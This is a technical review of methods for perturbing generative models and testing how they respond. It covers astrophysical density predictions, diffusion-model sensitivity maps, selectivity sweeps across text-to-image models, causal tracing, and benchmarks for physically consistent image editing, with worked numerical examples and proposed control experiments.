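Suppose a 0.05 pc layer contributes 80 units and a 0.4 pc layer contributes 20. The typical width is 0.076 pc. Multiplying the wide layer by 1.5 raises the column density by 10%, but it also raises the typical width to 0.088 pc, and the estimated density falls by 5.4%. In general, a small addition lowers the estimate if the strengthened layer is more than 2.72 times the typical width. The formula would therefore show the same "paradox" on some edited maps, even though it estimated density in simulated clouds to within about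 0.25 dex, or a factor of 1.8. (A dex is a factor of ten.)

Mass weighting can also explain a change of sign between layers. As the strengthened layer gets wider, more of its gas lies in thin surroundings, so a small edit should raise the average for narrow layers and lower it for wide ones. But this effect changes the sign only once at any one place, and Zhao and colleagues describe an erratic response that alternates between neighbouring scales. If the response at one place goes up, down and up again, mass weighting is probably not the whole explanation.

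The model also may not have learned to make this distinction. It receives only the column density map, so it can recognise added thin gas only from its shape. In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, density usually increases with column density, so adding gas should raise the prediction. Mass weighting could explain the fall, but the published results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### The anomaly that did not shrink

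Mass weighting can't explain the persistent anomaly, because its effect disappears as f approaches 1. In the table, the change from strengthening thin gas is only 0.1% at f = 1.01.

Unmatched noise could explain an anomaly that doesn't vary with the size of the edit. If the edited and unedited runs used different noise, their ratio would differ from 1 even without an edit. Suppose the unedited prediction happens to be 20% too low at one spot. Dividing by it gives a ratio of about 1.25 there, and if the tester reuses that prediction, the same spot will appear at every value of f.

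Zhao and colleagues don't mention seeds, repeated samples or a run at f = 1.00. They may have matched the noise without reporting it, but with this sampler that would have meant matching the starting noise and the noise at all 1,000 steps. Repeated runs are feasible in this kind of work. *Radio-astronomical Image Reconstruction with Conditional Denoising Diffusion Model* (2024) reports 20 runs of its model on the same input and maps the standard deviation at each pixel.

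With all the noise fixed, the prediction is a continuous function of the input map, so the response must shrink to zero as the edit does. If the 1,000 steps amplify tiny differences, the response may become small only when the edit is very small. An anomaly at f = 1.01 could therefore be a real sign of instability, but one at f = 1.00 could not come from the edit, because the input is unchanged.

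Zhao and colleagues' readout doesn't fit well with their explanation that the model falls back on what it learned in training and ignores the input. If the model drew the same false clump whatever the input, the clump would appear in both predictions and cancel in the ratio, which should then be 1, with no anomaly.

### The reference and the region

The reference is the authors' own reconstruction from a flat map, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that such a map can't determine a unique three-dimensional cloud. Their method aims to match the mean, maximum and spread of the density along each line of sight rather than the true arrangement of the gas. In simulated clouds, its mean densities were about 0.1 dex (roughly 20%) too low, with a scatter of 0.3 dex (a factor of 2). A straight filament seen end-on can cause much larger errors.

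Some of this error cancels when Zhao and colleagues divide one reconstruction by another. The assumed depths matter more because they determine whether the added gas counts as thin or dense. A fair comparison needs the mass-weighted average, which Li and Zhao already used to check their method.

The test also covers only one region, NGC 1333, which is forming stars, while the training simulations left out star formation. Resolution may also be a problem, because the finest training maps cover 4 pc with 128 pixels, or 0.031 pc per pixel. The narrowest layer in the test would be less than two pixels wide at that resolution.

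Two tests by Xu and colleagues, however, give good independent reasons to suspect that the model misjudges scale. They measured a total error of 110% on a simulation that came from a different code and left out gravity between parts of the gas. When they halved the resolution of a map of one real cloud, the predicted density fell by half.

*Equation vs. AI* reports larger errors on another simulated cloud. The model's predictions were too low by about 0.5 dex (a factor of 3) in thin gas and 1 dex (a factor of 10) in dense gas. However, the paper also reports in the same passage that the model overestimates thin gas, so the direction of that error is unclear. In the Cygnus-X region, the model predicted a much higher density for one patch of thin gas from a close-up than from the whole map, while the formula gave consistent estimates for both. The model's result here is easier to interpret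 than the negative response because the patch contains the same gas in both maps, so its density should not depend on the crop.

### A similar test in cosmology

In *Super-Resolution Emulation of Large Cosmological Fields with a 3D Conditional Diffusion Model* (2023), Rouhiainen, Gira and colleagues trained a model to turn coarse simulations of dark matter into detailed maps of gas. They had only one detailed simulation to train on, with one set of cosmological parameters, so they tested the model on coarse inputs with different parameters.

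Rouhiainen (2023) gives the details in *Cosmology at the Field Level with Probabilistic Machine Learning*. The test raised and lowered two parameters by 5% each: σ₈, which measures how clumpy matter is, and Ω_M, matter's share of the universe's energy. All the coarse simulations started from the same initial seed. For each setting, the model generated eight detailed volumes from different parts of the coarse simulation. The test measured the power spectrum, which describes how strongly density varies at each scale.

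Changing σ₈ by 5% should change the small-scale power by about 10% in the same direction. Raising it produced roughly the expected increase down to wavelengths of about 30 million light years, while lowering it reduced the power only slightly. At smaller scales, the power rose significantly in all four tests, whether the parameter was raised or lowered.

Rouhiainen suspects that the model failed to remove all the pixel noise. This would explain why the power rose each time, since leftover noise adds power whatever the direction of the edit. The noise would also matter most at small scales, where the real variations are weak. A different noise schedule gave similar results. Rouhiainen concludes that the model is very sensitive to unfamiliar inputs and needs to be trained on simulations with other parameter values. This is a much more limited claim than saying the model hasn't learned physics.

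The same model passed another test, which used the faint ripples that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of matter. The model's output contained these ripples when the coarse input did, and not otherwise. The ripples are larger than the blocks in which the model generates its output, so it could have passed mostly by following the input.

Two features of the cosmology test would have helped with the gas maps. The first is that it compared outputs by their power spectra, which measure the amount of structure at each scale and ignore its position. When Rouhiainen and colleagues generated 25 outputs from one input, the outputs agreed at large scales but were almost uncorrelated at small ones. A pixel-by-pixel ratio of two such outputs would therefore mostly reflect chance at small scales.

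The other is to make opposite edits. Suppose raising a parameter multiplies the power by 1.25 and lowering it multiplies the power by 1.15. The average rise of 20% is a general response to any edit, and only the remaining 5 percentage points either way follow the parameter. Zhao and colleagues only added gas, so they couldn't separate these two effects. Leftover noise could also have caused some of the scattered changes they saw at f = 3.

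### Runs that would settle it

The easiest check needs no new predictions. Zhao and colleagues could calculate the mass-weighted averages of the edited and unedited reconstructions and plot the ratio of the two as the reference. If the ratio also falls where the model's prediction fell, the paradox disappears. They could also run the formula from *Equation vs. AI* on the same edited maps to see whether a method they trust responds the same way.

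The next checks need the model:

1. **No edit.** Run the model at f = 1.00 to measure the noise floor, first with the same noise and then with new noise.
2. **Many matched pairs.** Repeat each edit with different noise, matched within each pair. If the ratio at one place varies by 0.2 between pairs, a fall of 4% needs about 100 pairs to reach two standard errors.
3. **Smaller edits.** If the anomaly survives matching at f = 1.01, try 1.001 and 1.0001. A very sensitive model will still respond less and less at some point.
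4. **Opposite edits.** Multiply the layer by 0.5 as well as by 1.5. In the worked example, halving the thin gas raises the average from 9,100 to 9,526, while adding half as much again lowers it to 8,715. A model that reacts to any disturbance would tend to move the same way both times.
5. **A smoother edit.** Zhao and colleagues also describe an edit that changes all the layers together, so that the balance between large and small structures shifts gradually. They propose it for making training data and report no test of the model with it. It should resemble natural differences between clouds more closely than a boost to one layer does.

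The most informative test would use simulated clouds that the model has not seen, because their true density is known. The tester could add gas to a cloud, project it and calculate the correct average density. One cloud is not enough, because the same extra column density could be a thin haze or a compact clump. Both produce the same input map, so no model could be right about both. The tester should therefore calculate the expected response from many simulated clouds with similar maps. If the prediction still falls where the true average usually rises, the model has a fault in how it estimates density.

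## Perturbing the noise, the latent image and the prompt in diffusion models

The gas map that Zhao and colleagues edited is a condition, which stays the same from the first denoising step to the last. A diffusion model also takes in a noisy picture at every step. A tester who can run the model's code can change that picture, the denoiser's output or the encoded prompt at any step, and so can investigate, for example, when the image's subject becomes fixed. The expected response is hard to state, because few people have an intuition about what adding 5% to a latent image should do.

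### Adding noise and removing it again

In a forward-backward experiment, the tester adds a chosen amount of noise to a picture and has the model denoise the result. A little noise changes only details, such as the pattern of a dog's fur. Beyond a certain noise level, the dog usually turns into something else, though the new picture may keep some low-level features of the old one.

In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) used such experiments to study which parts of a picture change together. They start from the idea that pictures are hierarchical, in the way that a dog has a head and the head has ears and eyes. If the noise destroys only the information about an ear, one small region should change, but many regions should change at once if it destroys the information that there is a dog.

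To measure this, they divide the picture into regions and let σ_i be the amount by which region i changes. Repeating the experiment with new noise gives the covariance of the changes in any two regions, C_ij, which they average over many starting pictures. They then calculate

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}, \qquad C_{ij} = \langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle - \langle\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_j\rangle$$

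This is the dynamical susceptibility, χ, a quantity borrowed from physics. If 49 regions change independently, χ is 1. If they form seven blocks of seven, and the regions in each block always change together, χ is 7. So χ estimates how many regions a typical block contains. Each run must use different noise, because χ is calculated from how the result varies with the noise.

Sclocchi and colleagues derive the expected response from artificial data. They start with one symbol, the class, and replace it with one of eight equivalent pairs of symbols. They replace each symbol in that pair the same way, and so on for nine levels, which gives 512 visible symbols. For these data, they can calculate the perfect denoiser exactly, without training a network.

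The calculation shows a critical noise level. Below it, the denoised sequence keeps its class, and above it the class is lost. Near the critical level, changes reach the top of the tree and so affect large blocks of visible symbols. If ε is the noise level and ε* the critical one, the distance over which changes are correlated grows as

$$\xi \sim |\epsilon - \epsilon^*|^{-\nu}$$

in the limit of infinitely many levels, where ν depends on the rules for replacing symbols. The prediction for real data is therefore that χ should rise, peak where the class changes, and fall again.

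The image experiments used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with 344 starting photographs and 128 runs for each. They divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid and described each region by its CLIP features. The susceptibility peaked at about 60–70% of the way to pure noise, which is also where the class changed. For a language model that fills in masked words, it peaked when about 60% of the text was masked, with changes correlated over seven or eight tokens.

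Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the calculation for random fields with correlated neighbours but no hierarchy, to test whether the correlation between neighbouring regions of any photograph could alone explain the blocks of change. In these fields, the correlation length kept growing all the way to pure noise.

That control rules out one explanation of the peak, but a peak can also occur without a hierarchy. For example, suppose a model has memorized 1,000 unrelated pictures, each with 49 regions, and has learned nothing about parts and wholes. After noise is added, it returns either the original picture or one of the others. Each region changes in 90% of runs when the model switches pictures and in 10% when it doesn't. With very little noise, the model never switches and χ is 1. When it switches half the time, χ is about 32. With pure noise, it switches 99.9% of the time, so the regions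 have little variation in common and χ drops to about 1.3.

In this flat model, opposite corners are as strongly correlated as neighbours, whereas in a hierarchical one the correlation should fall off gradually with distance. Sclocchi and colleagues report a gradual fall in photographs, following a power law at the critical level, and this is better evidence for hierarchy than the peak is. But no two regions of a 7 × 7 grid are more than about 8.5 steps apart, which is a short range for identifying a power law. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) cites the transition as showing that the structure is "genuinely hierarchical", which seems a little strong for the image data.

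The readout may also add some correlation. CLIP's image network computes each region's features from the whole picture, so when a dog becomes a cat, the features for the grass may change even if the grass doesn't. A tester could check this by pasting a cat over the dog, leaving the grass unchanged, and counting the regions whose features change.

### Which pixels the denoiser uses

One can also make a much smaller edit, changing one pixel of the noisy picture very slightly, and measure how the output of a single denoising step changes. Repeating this for every input pixel gives each output pixel a sensitivity map, which is one row of the denoiser's Jacobian. (Bear and colleagues used the same derivative to follow surfaces through a video predictor.) In models trained on varied photographs, the map is a blob around the output pixel, wide at high noise and shrinking as the noise falls.

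Two other explanations, which contradict each other, need to be ruled out before that blob can be read as something the model has learned about objects.

The first, by Kamb and Ganguli, attributes locality to the network's design. It begins with a puzzle. For a finite set of training pictures x_1, x_2 and so on, a formula gives the denoiser with the lowest possible training error:

$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - a_t x_i\|^2}{2 b_t^2}\right)$$

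The optimal denoiser outputs an average of the training pictures, weighted by how well each one fits the noisy input. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the closest picture, so this denoiser can only reproduce its training set. Real models produce new pictures, so something must stop them from reaching this optimum.

Kamb and Ganguli answer that a convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited patch and applies the same rule everywhere. Each pixel then moves towards the training patch that best matches its surroundings, so the result mixes pieces of many pictures. When they built these two restrictions into the formula, it produced pictures that closely resembled those of a simple trained network. But they had to fit the patch size at each noise level to the trained network, so their theory doesn't predict how large a patch a model will use.

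Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute locality to the data instead. Their comparison is the best possible linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits the picture into principal components, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation in the training set, and multiplies each one by

$$\frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + 1}$$

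where SNR is the variance of that component in the data divided by the variance of the noise. Strong patterns pass through almost unchanged, and the filter suppresses the weak ones.

Two pixels are enough to see how this produces locality. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as for close neighbours. The components are their sum, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1. With noise of variance 1, the weights are 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 and 0.1/1.1 = 0.09, and the estimate of the first pixel works out as

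$$\hat{x}_1 = 0.37\,x_1 + 0.28\,x_2$$

The filter weights the neighbouring pixel almost as heavily as the pixel itself. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, the estimate becomes 0.95x₁ + 0.04x₂. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the second coefficient would be zero at every noise level. Distant pixels in varied photographs are only weakly correlated, so the filter's map is a blob that shrinks as the noise falls, even though the filter contains no network and no representation of objects.

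Lukoianov and colleagues compared this filter with a trained U-Net, which is convolutional, and a trained transformer, in which every patch can draw on every other. All three had similar maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small, varied photographs. On centred portraits, the maps were no longer simple blobs. Their shape depended on the pixel's position, and they could link one eye to the other.

In the most convincing test, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour, so all the pixels in the W varied together. They then trained a U-Net from scratch on these pictures. At low noise, its maps took the shape of a W instead of the usual small blobs, so a convolutional design evidently doesn't force a network to be local. The test is also a good positive control because the researchers planted the W themselves.

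They also measured how well each account predicts the pictures that a trained U-Net generates from the same starting noise. The table gives R² from the first version of their paper, where a negative score means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The fourth row is the method from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which also combines denoisers that each use a local patch.

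| Stand-in for the trained network | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum for the training set | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches fitted to the network (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches of flexible shape fitted to the network | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Patches calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
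| A second U-Net with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The linear filter beats Kamb and Ganguli's model on all three datasets, though on CIFAR-10 the flexible patches have a higher R² than the filter. Calculating the patches from the data works best, which supports the data account. But the formulas still miss a lot. On digits, a second network (last row) predicts the first almost perfectly, while the best formula accounts for only half of the variation. Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the quality of the pictures, but that its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

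A local response to a perturbation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than pixel correlations. Suppose a tester adds a dot to a half-noised street scene and the output changes only near the dot. The linear filter would respond the same way. Comparing the model with an untrained network wouldn't reveal this problem, because the untrained network has learned neither the correlations nor anything about streets. A better control is to calculate the filter from the training pictures at the same noise level and use it as the baseline in the skill score.

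The same baseline applies to edits made partway through generation. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* describes how a linear model predicts what a perturbation at a given time will do to the final picture.

A linear filter has the same map for a given output pixel whatever the picture shows. A denoiser that has learned about objects should have maps that depend on the picture, for example by stretching along the edge of a car and stopping at its outline. Lukoianov and colleagues assume a fixed map, which they call a strong assumption. They averaged each map over 32 samples, which removes most of this variation, so a tester looking for scene structure should compare maps between pictures before averaging.

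The noise level also matters. According to a conference talk, *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, local denoisers can work early and late in denoising but must fail during a narrow transition in between. Experiments on handwritten digits located this transition. If the result extends to photographs, the transition is the most promising place to look for responses that local filtering can't explain.

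### One probe on 23 models

Sensitivity maps examine one entry point in one model at a time. Mu perturbed three entry points in 23 text-to-image models, and criticised single quality scores for hiding which part of a response has changed. Five of the models were ordinary ones, called teachers, that take 20 to 50 steps. The other 18 were students, trained to do the same job in one to eight steps.

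The three entry points are the encoded prompt, the latent image going into the denoiser and the estimate coming out of it. Mu perturbed the prompt once per picture and the other two at every step. At each point the edit took one of three forms, where h is the array of numbers at that point, m and d are its typical mean and standard deviation, and n is random noise:

- **Shift:** h + s·m
- **Added noise:** h + s·d·n
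- **Rescaling:** (1 + s)·h

The strength s was 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, which makes 54 edits per model. For each edit, Mu generated pictures from up to 2,000 captions and measured how far the whole set had moved from the unedited set, using the squared distance behind the FID. The selectivity ratio is then

$$R = \frac{\text{distance moved after the shift}}{\text{larger of the distances after added noise and rescaling}}$$

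If a shift moves the pictures by 30, noise by 10 and rescaling by 6, R is 3.

The main result, for the latent image, is that only the four rectified-flow models had a sustained band. Mu counts a model as having one if the lower end of its 90% interval for R is above 1 for at least three of the four strengths from 0.05 to 0.3. Rectified-flow models learn to denoise differently from the denoiser described at the start of the report, which estimates the noise n in a mixture. A rectified-flow model mixes the picture x and the noise along a straight line, (1 − t)x + tn, and learns the direction of that line, n − x.

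| Model | Learns to estimate | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | Direction | 13.01 | 12.37 | 8.22 | 3.96 |
| SD3.5-Turbo (student) | Direction | 8.88 | 15.27 | 7.23 | 3.21 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 28 steps | Direction | 2.17 | 7.31 | 4.23 | 1.18 |
| FLUX.1-schnell (student) | Direction | 2.03 | 3.61 | 5.53 | 2.73 |
| PixArt-α | Noise | 0.61 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
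| PixArt-LCM (student) | Noise | 9.53 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| SDXL | Noise | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SD1.5 | Noise | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

SD3.5 and FLUX also share a large text encoder, T5, which SDXL and SD1.5 lack, so T5 could have caused the difference. PixArt-α, the control, uses T5 but learns to estimate noise, and it doesn't have the band.

This rules out T5 as a sufficient cause, but other explanations remain. One is that SD3.5 and FLUX compress pictures into latent images with 16 channels, while the other three families use 4. The size of the shift also depends on each model's typical mean. If that mean is three times as large relative to the spread in one model as in another, a shift of the same nominal strength is also three times as large relative to the spread. The squared distance could then be about nine times as large, even if both models treat shifts in the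 same way. Adding shifts of equal size relative to the spread would test this.

The count of 23 models also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Students inherit much from their teachers, so the sweep effectively compares five families, two of which, SD3.5 and FLUX, use rectified flow. Picking two of the five families at random would give that pair one time in ten. The sweep includes no rectified-flow model without T5, and both rectified-flow students were trained with the same adversarial method. Mu says the criterion requires a band instead of a single high value because PixArt-LCM's ratio at the lowest strength is higher than that of either FLUX model. The criterion therefore needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

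The intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between seeds, because Mu measured most of the students with one generation seed. This hardly matters for a contrast as large as 13.01 and 0.36, but it matters a good deal for a secondary result about the denoiser's output. At four steps, students trained adversarially had the lowest ratios in their families, but on SDXL the adversarial student scored 0.66 and the next lowest 0.68. Among one-step SDXL students, the adversarial student scored higher than another, at 0.49 compared with 0.35.

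Perturbing the encoded prompt didn't separate the models by type. Shifts had the largest effect in every model, with peak ratios from about 2.7 to 26.

Even if the main result holds for every rectified-flow model, it concerns the training objective, and the test doesn't specify how a shadow, a reflection or an umbrella should change. Mu also points out that a model's configuration file already shows whether it uses rectified flow, so no probe is needed. The result is more useful as a warning to testers that the same edit to a latent image can have very different effects on two models because of how they learned to denoise, so it is risky to attribute the difference to what the models have learned about scenes.

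### Which part of the model carries the prompt

Instead of measuring the effect of damage, a tester can damage the prompt and see which repair undoes it. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted this method, called causal tracing, from work on language models. For Stable Diffusion and a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", it works as follows:

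1. Generate the picture normally and save the activations of every layer.
2. Add random noise to the encoding of "Van Gogh" and generate again, which loses the style.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but copy in the saved activations of one layer at every step.
4. Score how well the new picture matches the original prompt, using CLIP.

If the style comes back, the copied layer contains enough information about the style to override the damage. Basu and colleagues ran this test for objects, styles, colours and actions. They left out counts and viewpoints because the undamaged model often got those wrong.

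In the 70-layer denoiser, several layers could restore each attribute, and the set of layers differed between attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, by contrast, the only place that mattered for all four attributes was the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject. Basu and colleagues then edited that layer to remove artistic styles and trademarked objects from the model in under a second.

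The successful editing supports the location less strongly than it appears to. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) cites research on language models in which editing layers that tracing had not identified also changed stored facts. Tracing and editing may therefore test different things. The damage is also unnatural, since a noisy encoding of "Van Gogh" doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing it with the encoding of "Monet" would keep the input in-distribution and show whether the copied layer can turn one real style into another.

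Nguyen and colleagues also revised the picture of the denoiser. They looked at individual parameters instead of whole layers, and asked how a score J for a concept would change if a parameter w were set to zero. Trying this for every parameter would take far too long, so they estimate the change as

$$w\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}$$

which they can calculate for all the parameters at once. They hypothesised that each concept depends on a small number of parameters and that removing these would leave other concepts alone. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a few parameters can be scattered over many layers.

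The results largely supported the first half of the hypothesis. Removing the parameters for "garbage truck" reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of garbage trucks from 85.6% to 3.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on the other classes in the test from 77.4% to 63.7%. For chain saws, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 0% on the target and from 79.2% to 69.2% on the other classes. In the terms of the BERT experiments, the edits were nearly complete but only moderately selective.

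They also looked for parameters that suppress a concept, so that removing them makes the concept more likely to appear. Basu and colleagues' procedure is poorly suited to finding these because it searches for layers that restore an attribute, so a layer that suppresses the attribute would look unimportant.

### When the prompt stops mattering

The simplest way to find out how long a model uses its condition is to remove the condition partway through generation. Zhou, Wei and Yu (2025), in *Scale Your Instructions*, did this with OmniGen, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. At a chosen step, they replaced the input picture with a plain white one and the instruction with blank tokens. Replacing them after step 20 of 50 made very little difference to the output.

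A model's response to a blank input is usually hard to interpret because the input is unfamiliar. Here the model doesn't respond, and the unfamiliarity makes that result more convincing. If even a white picture has no effect, the model is hardly using its condition by then, probably because the half-finished picture already contains what the instruction asked for.

A new prompt may still change the picture because, unlike a blank condition, it describes something that isn't there yet. Görgün and colleagues test this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, using 100 seeds per estimate. They switch the prompt during generation to find when the model fixes a concept.

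For example, suppose a tester starts with the prompt "a quiet street" and switches to "a quiet street with a bicycle" during generation. A bicycle appears in 96 of 100 pictures when the switch happens at step 5, in 58 at step 15 and in 7 at step 25. The tester also needs to count the bicycles in pictures made with "a quiet street" and no switch. If 3 of 100 such pictures contain a bicycle, the 7 at step 25 are barely above that baseline, and step 25 is too late to add a bicycle with this prompt.

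Switching in the other direction measures whether the bicycle still depends on the prompt. If the tester starts with the bicycle prompt and drops the bicycle at step 15, it may still appear in 80 of 100 pictures. So at the same step, most bicycles can survive without the word "bicycle", while adding the word could still produce one in more than half of the pictures that lack it. A single number for "when the concept is fixed" would hide this difference, so it's worth running both switches with the same seeds.

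Steps are also a poor unit for comparing models, because each sampler removes noise on its own schedule, so the same fraction of steps can leave quite different amounts of noise in the image. Chen and colleagues could move an object by intervening in the first 5 of 15 steps, and OmniGen no longer needed its input after 20 of 50. These fractions are similar, and the second leaves 60% of the steps remaining, close to where Sclocchi and colleagues found their peak, but the images may not have been equally noisy at those points. Reporting the signal-to-noise ratio at the time of the edit would make the results comparable.

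### Disrupting the blocks of a video model

When Esmati and colleagues corrupted the blocks of video models, they did so by adding noise. If h is the output of one block, they replace it with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\sigma(h)\,n$$

where n is random noise, σ(h) is the spread of the activations, and α sets the strength. Scaling by σ(h) keeps a given α comparable between blocks. They disrupt one block throughout a generation and compare the video with an undisturbed one from the same starting noise. For WAN-1.3B they did this for all 30 blocks in 180 scenes, or 5,400 disrupted videos.

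In WAN, the early blocks mattered most, but later ones also had some effect. The effect was more concentrated in the first few blocks in CogVideoX-2B. LTX-2B was more sensitive in its first and last blocks than in its middle ones. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the models establish physical structure early and pass it on through the network.

The difficulty is how they score a video. They run it backwards through the model until it becomes noise, record the activations along the way, and feed these to the linear classifiers they had trained to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The score is the classifier's evidence for "impossible" minus its evidence for "possible", and the response is the rise in this score after the disruption.

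Those classifiers learned from clean clips, such as ones of an object vanishing behind a screen. A disrupted video may blur or flicker, and their training doesn't determine how they should judge such a video. Blacked-out photographs pushed ResNet-50 towards "crossword puzzle" for a similar reason. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit bias from the classifier.

Running the model backwards to recover a video's noise adds another possible error. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the original video with only mild loss, but the classifiers' accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. The score evidently depends on following the model's path closely. A disrupted video may be harder to trace back to its noise than an ordinary one, which could change its score even if every object in it moves correctly.

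Damage to an early block passes through all the later blocks, so the early blocks may also seem more important for physics simply because disrupting them changes the video more. One control is to adjust α until disrupting each block changes the video by the same LPIPS distance, then compare the scores. Another is to score something unrelated to physics, such as whether the objects keep their colours. If the early blocks matter just as much for colour, their role isn't specific to physics.

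The best remedy is a measurement that doesn't require judging plausibility. Esmati and colleagues already use simulated clips of a ball thrown along a parabola, from which they decoded its starting position and speed. A tester could disrupt each block in turn while the model continues such a clip, then track the ball and fit a parabola to its path. A blurred ball that still follows the parabola would count as damage to the picture, and a sharp ball that drifts off it would count as damage to the motion.

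## Worked case: changing one thing in a scene and checking what else changes

Anyone with a photograph and an image editor can run this test, whereas disrupting a model's blocks requires its code and weights. The tester removes, moves or alters one object, or changes the light, then checks that the shadows, reflections and supports that depend on the edit change too, and that the rest of the picture stays the same. For example, if a vase is removed from a polished table, its shadow and reflection should disappear, and a book that was leaning against it should fall over. An editor that deletes only the vase would do well on a minimality test but still get the scene wrong.

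### Balls, mirrors and reflections

In *LINA*, Yu and Lu (2025) ran a version of this test on text-to-image models. They describe each picture with a causal scene graph, whose nodes are the parts of the prompt and the things in the picture. Arrows show what causes what, and other links show where things are. In the graph for "a red ball on a small mirror", the prompt leads to the ball and the mirror, and these lead to a reflection that the prompt doesn't mention. Getting the reflection right therefore takes two steps of inference, while the ball takes one.

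The test set has 287 prompts. Of these, 100 put a coloured shape on a mirror, 28 test density with objects in liquids or on a balance, and 159 describe strange scenes, such as a giant coin beneath a tiny elephant. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-Krea-dev each generated 50 pictures per prompt, for a combined total of 28,700. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B located the objects, and much of the judging then followed simple rules. For example, a reflection fails if it extends more than 15 pixels below the mirror's lower edge. Stable Diffusion got 80.4% of the mirror pictures and 54.2% of the density pictures right, and FLUX got 86.9% and 64.3%.

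Yu and Lu then masked one element of a picture and had the model regenerate it from what remained. The table uses the ball and its reflection as the example.

| What the model receives | What it regenerates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (baseline) | Reflection | 80.4% |
| Prompt and ball | Reflection | 81.1% |
| Prompt only (baseline) | Ball | 94.3% |
| Prompt and reflection | Ball | 94.9% |
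| Prompt and a reflection of the wrong colour | Ball | 94.0% match the prompt, 0.4% the reflection |
| Ball, no prompt | Reflection | 2.2% |
| Reflection, no prompt | Ball | 2.4% |

The ball's presence hardly helped the model draw the reflection, with a gain of only 0.7 points. Even if each rate came from all 5,000 of Stable Diffusion's mirror pictures, the standard error of that gain would be about 0.8 points, assuming independent samples. Yu and Lu conclude that the model uses the prompt, not the ball, to draw the reflection, so the prompt affects the ball and the reflection separately.

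They also blanked out parts of the encoded prompt. Without words like "on", the success rate for reflections fell to 5.2%, while the rate for the named objects was still 91.8%. Without the words for the object and its colour, the rate for objects fell to 3.1%, but the rate for reflections rose to 92.5%. These results fit the idea that the wording triggers a reflection directly. The second result also casts doubt on the reflection score, because it's hard to see how 92.5% of reflections can be correct when almost none of the pictures contain the right object.

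The evidence for separate links is weaker than it looks in the table. The prompt already gives the ball's colour and shape, so the visible ball adds little information. A sharper test would use the prompt "a ball on a mirror", recolour the ball in the picture from red to green, and check whether the regenerated reflection turns green. The rates of about 2% without a prompt also need a control. If the model can't complete a half-masked ball without a prompt either, those low rates come from a general difficulty with filling gaps, not a problem with reflections.

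The method the paper is named after strengthens the influence of words like "on" and puts more of the denoising steps early in the process, without retraining the image model. It raised Stable Diffusion's scores to 97.4% for mirrors and 92.3% for density. Apparently, the network could already draw most of these scenes. Park and colleagues found similar hidden abilities in small models. However, Qwen was used both to help choose the strength of the changes and to evaluate the results.

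### What the two directions can show

Yu and Lu point out that removing a tree removes its shadow, but covering the shadow doesn't remove the tree. The inpainting scores don't show this asymmetry. The raw scores are 81.1% for reflections and 94.9% for balls, but the baselines differ too, and the gains over them are nearly equal, at 0.7 points for reflections and 0.6 for balls.

A large difference between a model's scores in the two directions wouldn't show that it had learned which thing causes the other. Suppose 100 training pictures show 50 balls and 50 upright discs, all with round shadows. A table of these counts would predict a round shadow for every ball but a ball for only half the round shadows, even though it contains no information about cause. Equal scores are just as ambiguous. A red reflection is excellent evidence of a red ball, so a model that had learned perfectly how mirrors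 work would do well in both directions.

Masking hides part of the image without changing the scene, so the model only has to infer what was there. Testing whether it has learned the direction of cause and effect requires edits that change the scene. The tester can instruct an editing model to remove the ball and check that the reflection disappears, then instruct it to make the mirror matt in the original image and check that the ball stays.

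An editor that passes both tests responds as a causal model should, though it may have learned to do so from examples. *FreeDeshadow* (2026), for instance, describes an editor that removes a chosen object's shadow and keeps the object. The dataset built to train and test it has 154,571 examples.

### How well current editors do

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) has 900 tests built from photographs. People wrote an editing instruction for each photograph and marked the regions where the edit's physical effects should appear. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes/no questions about those regions, and people then reviewed the questions. To score an edited picture, GPT-5 answers each question from a crop of the relevant region.

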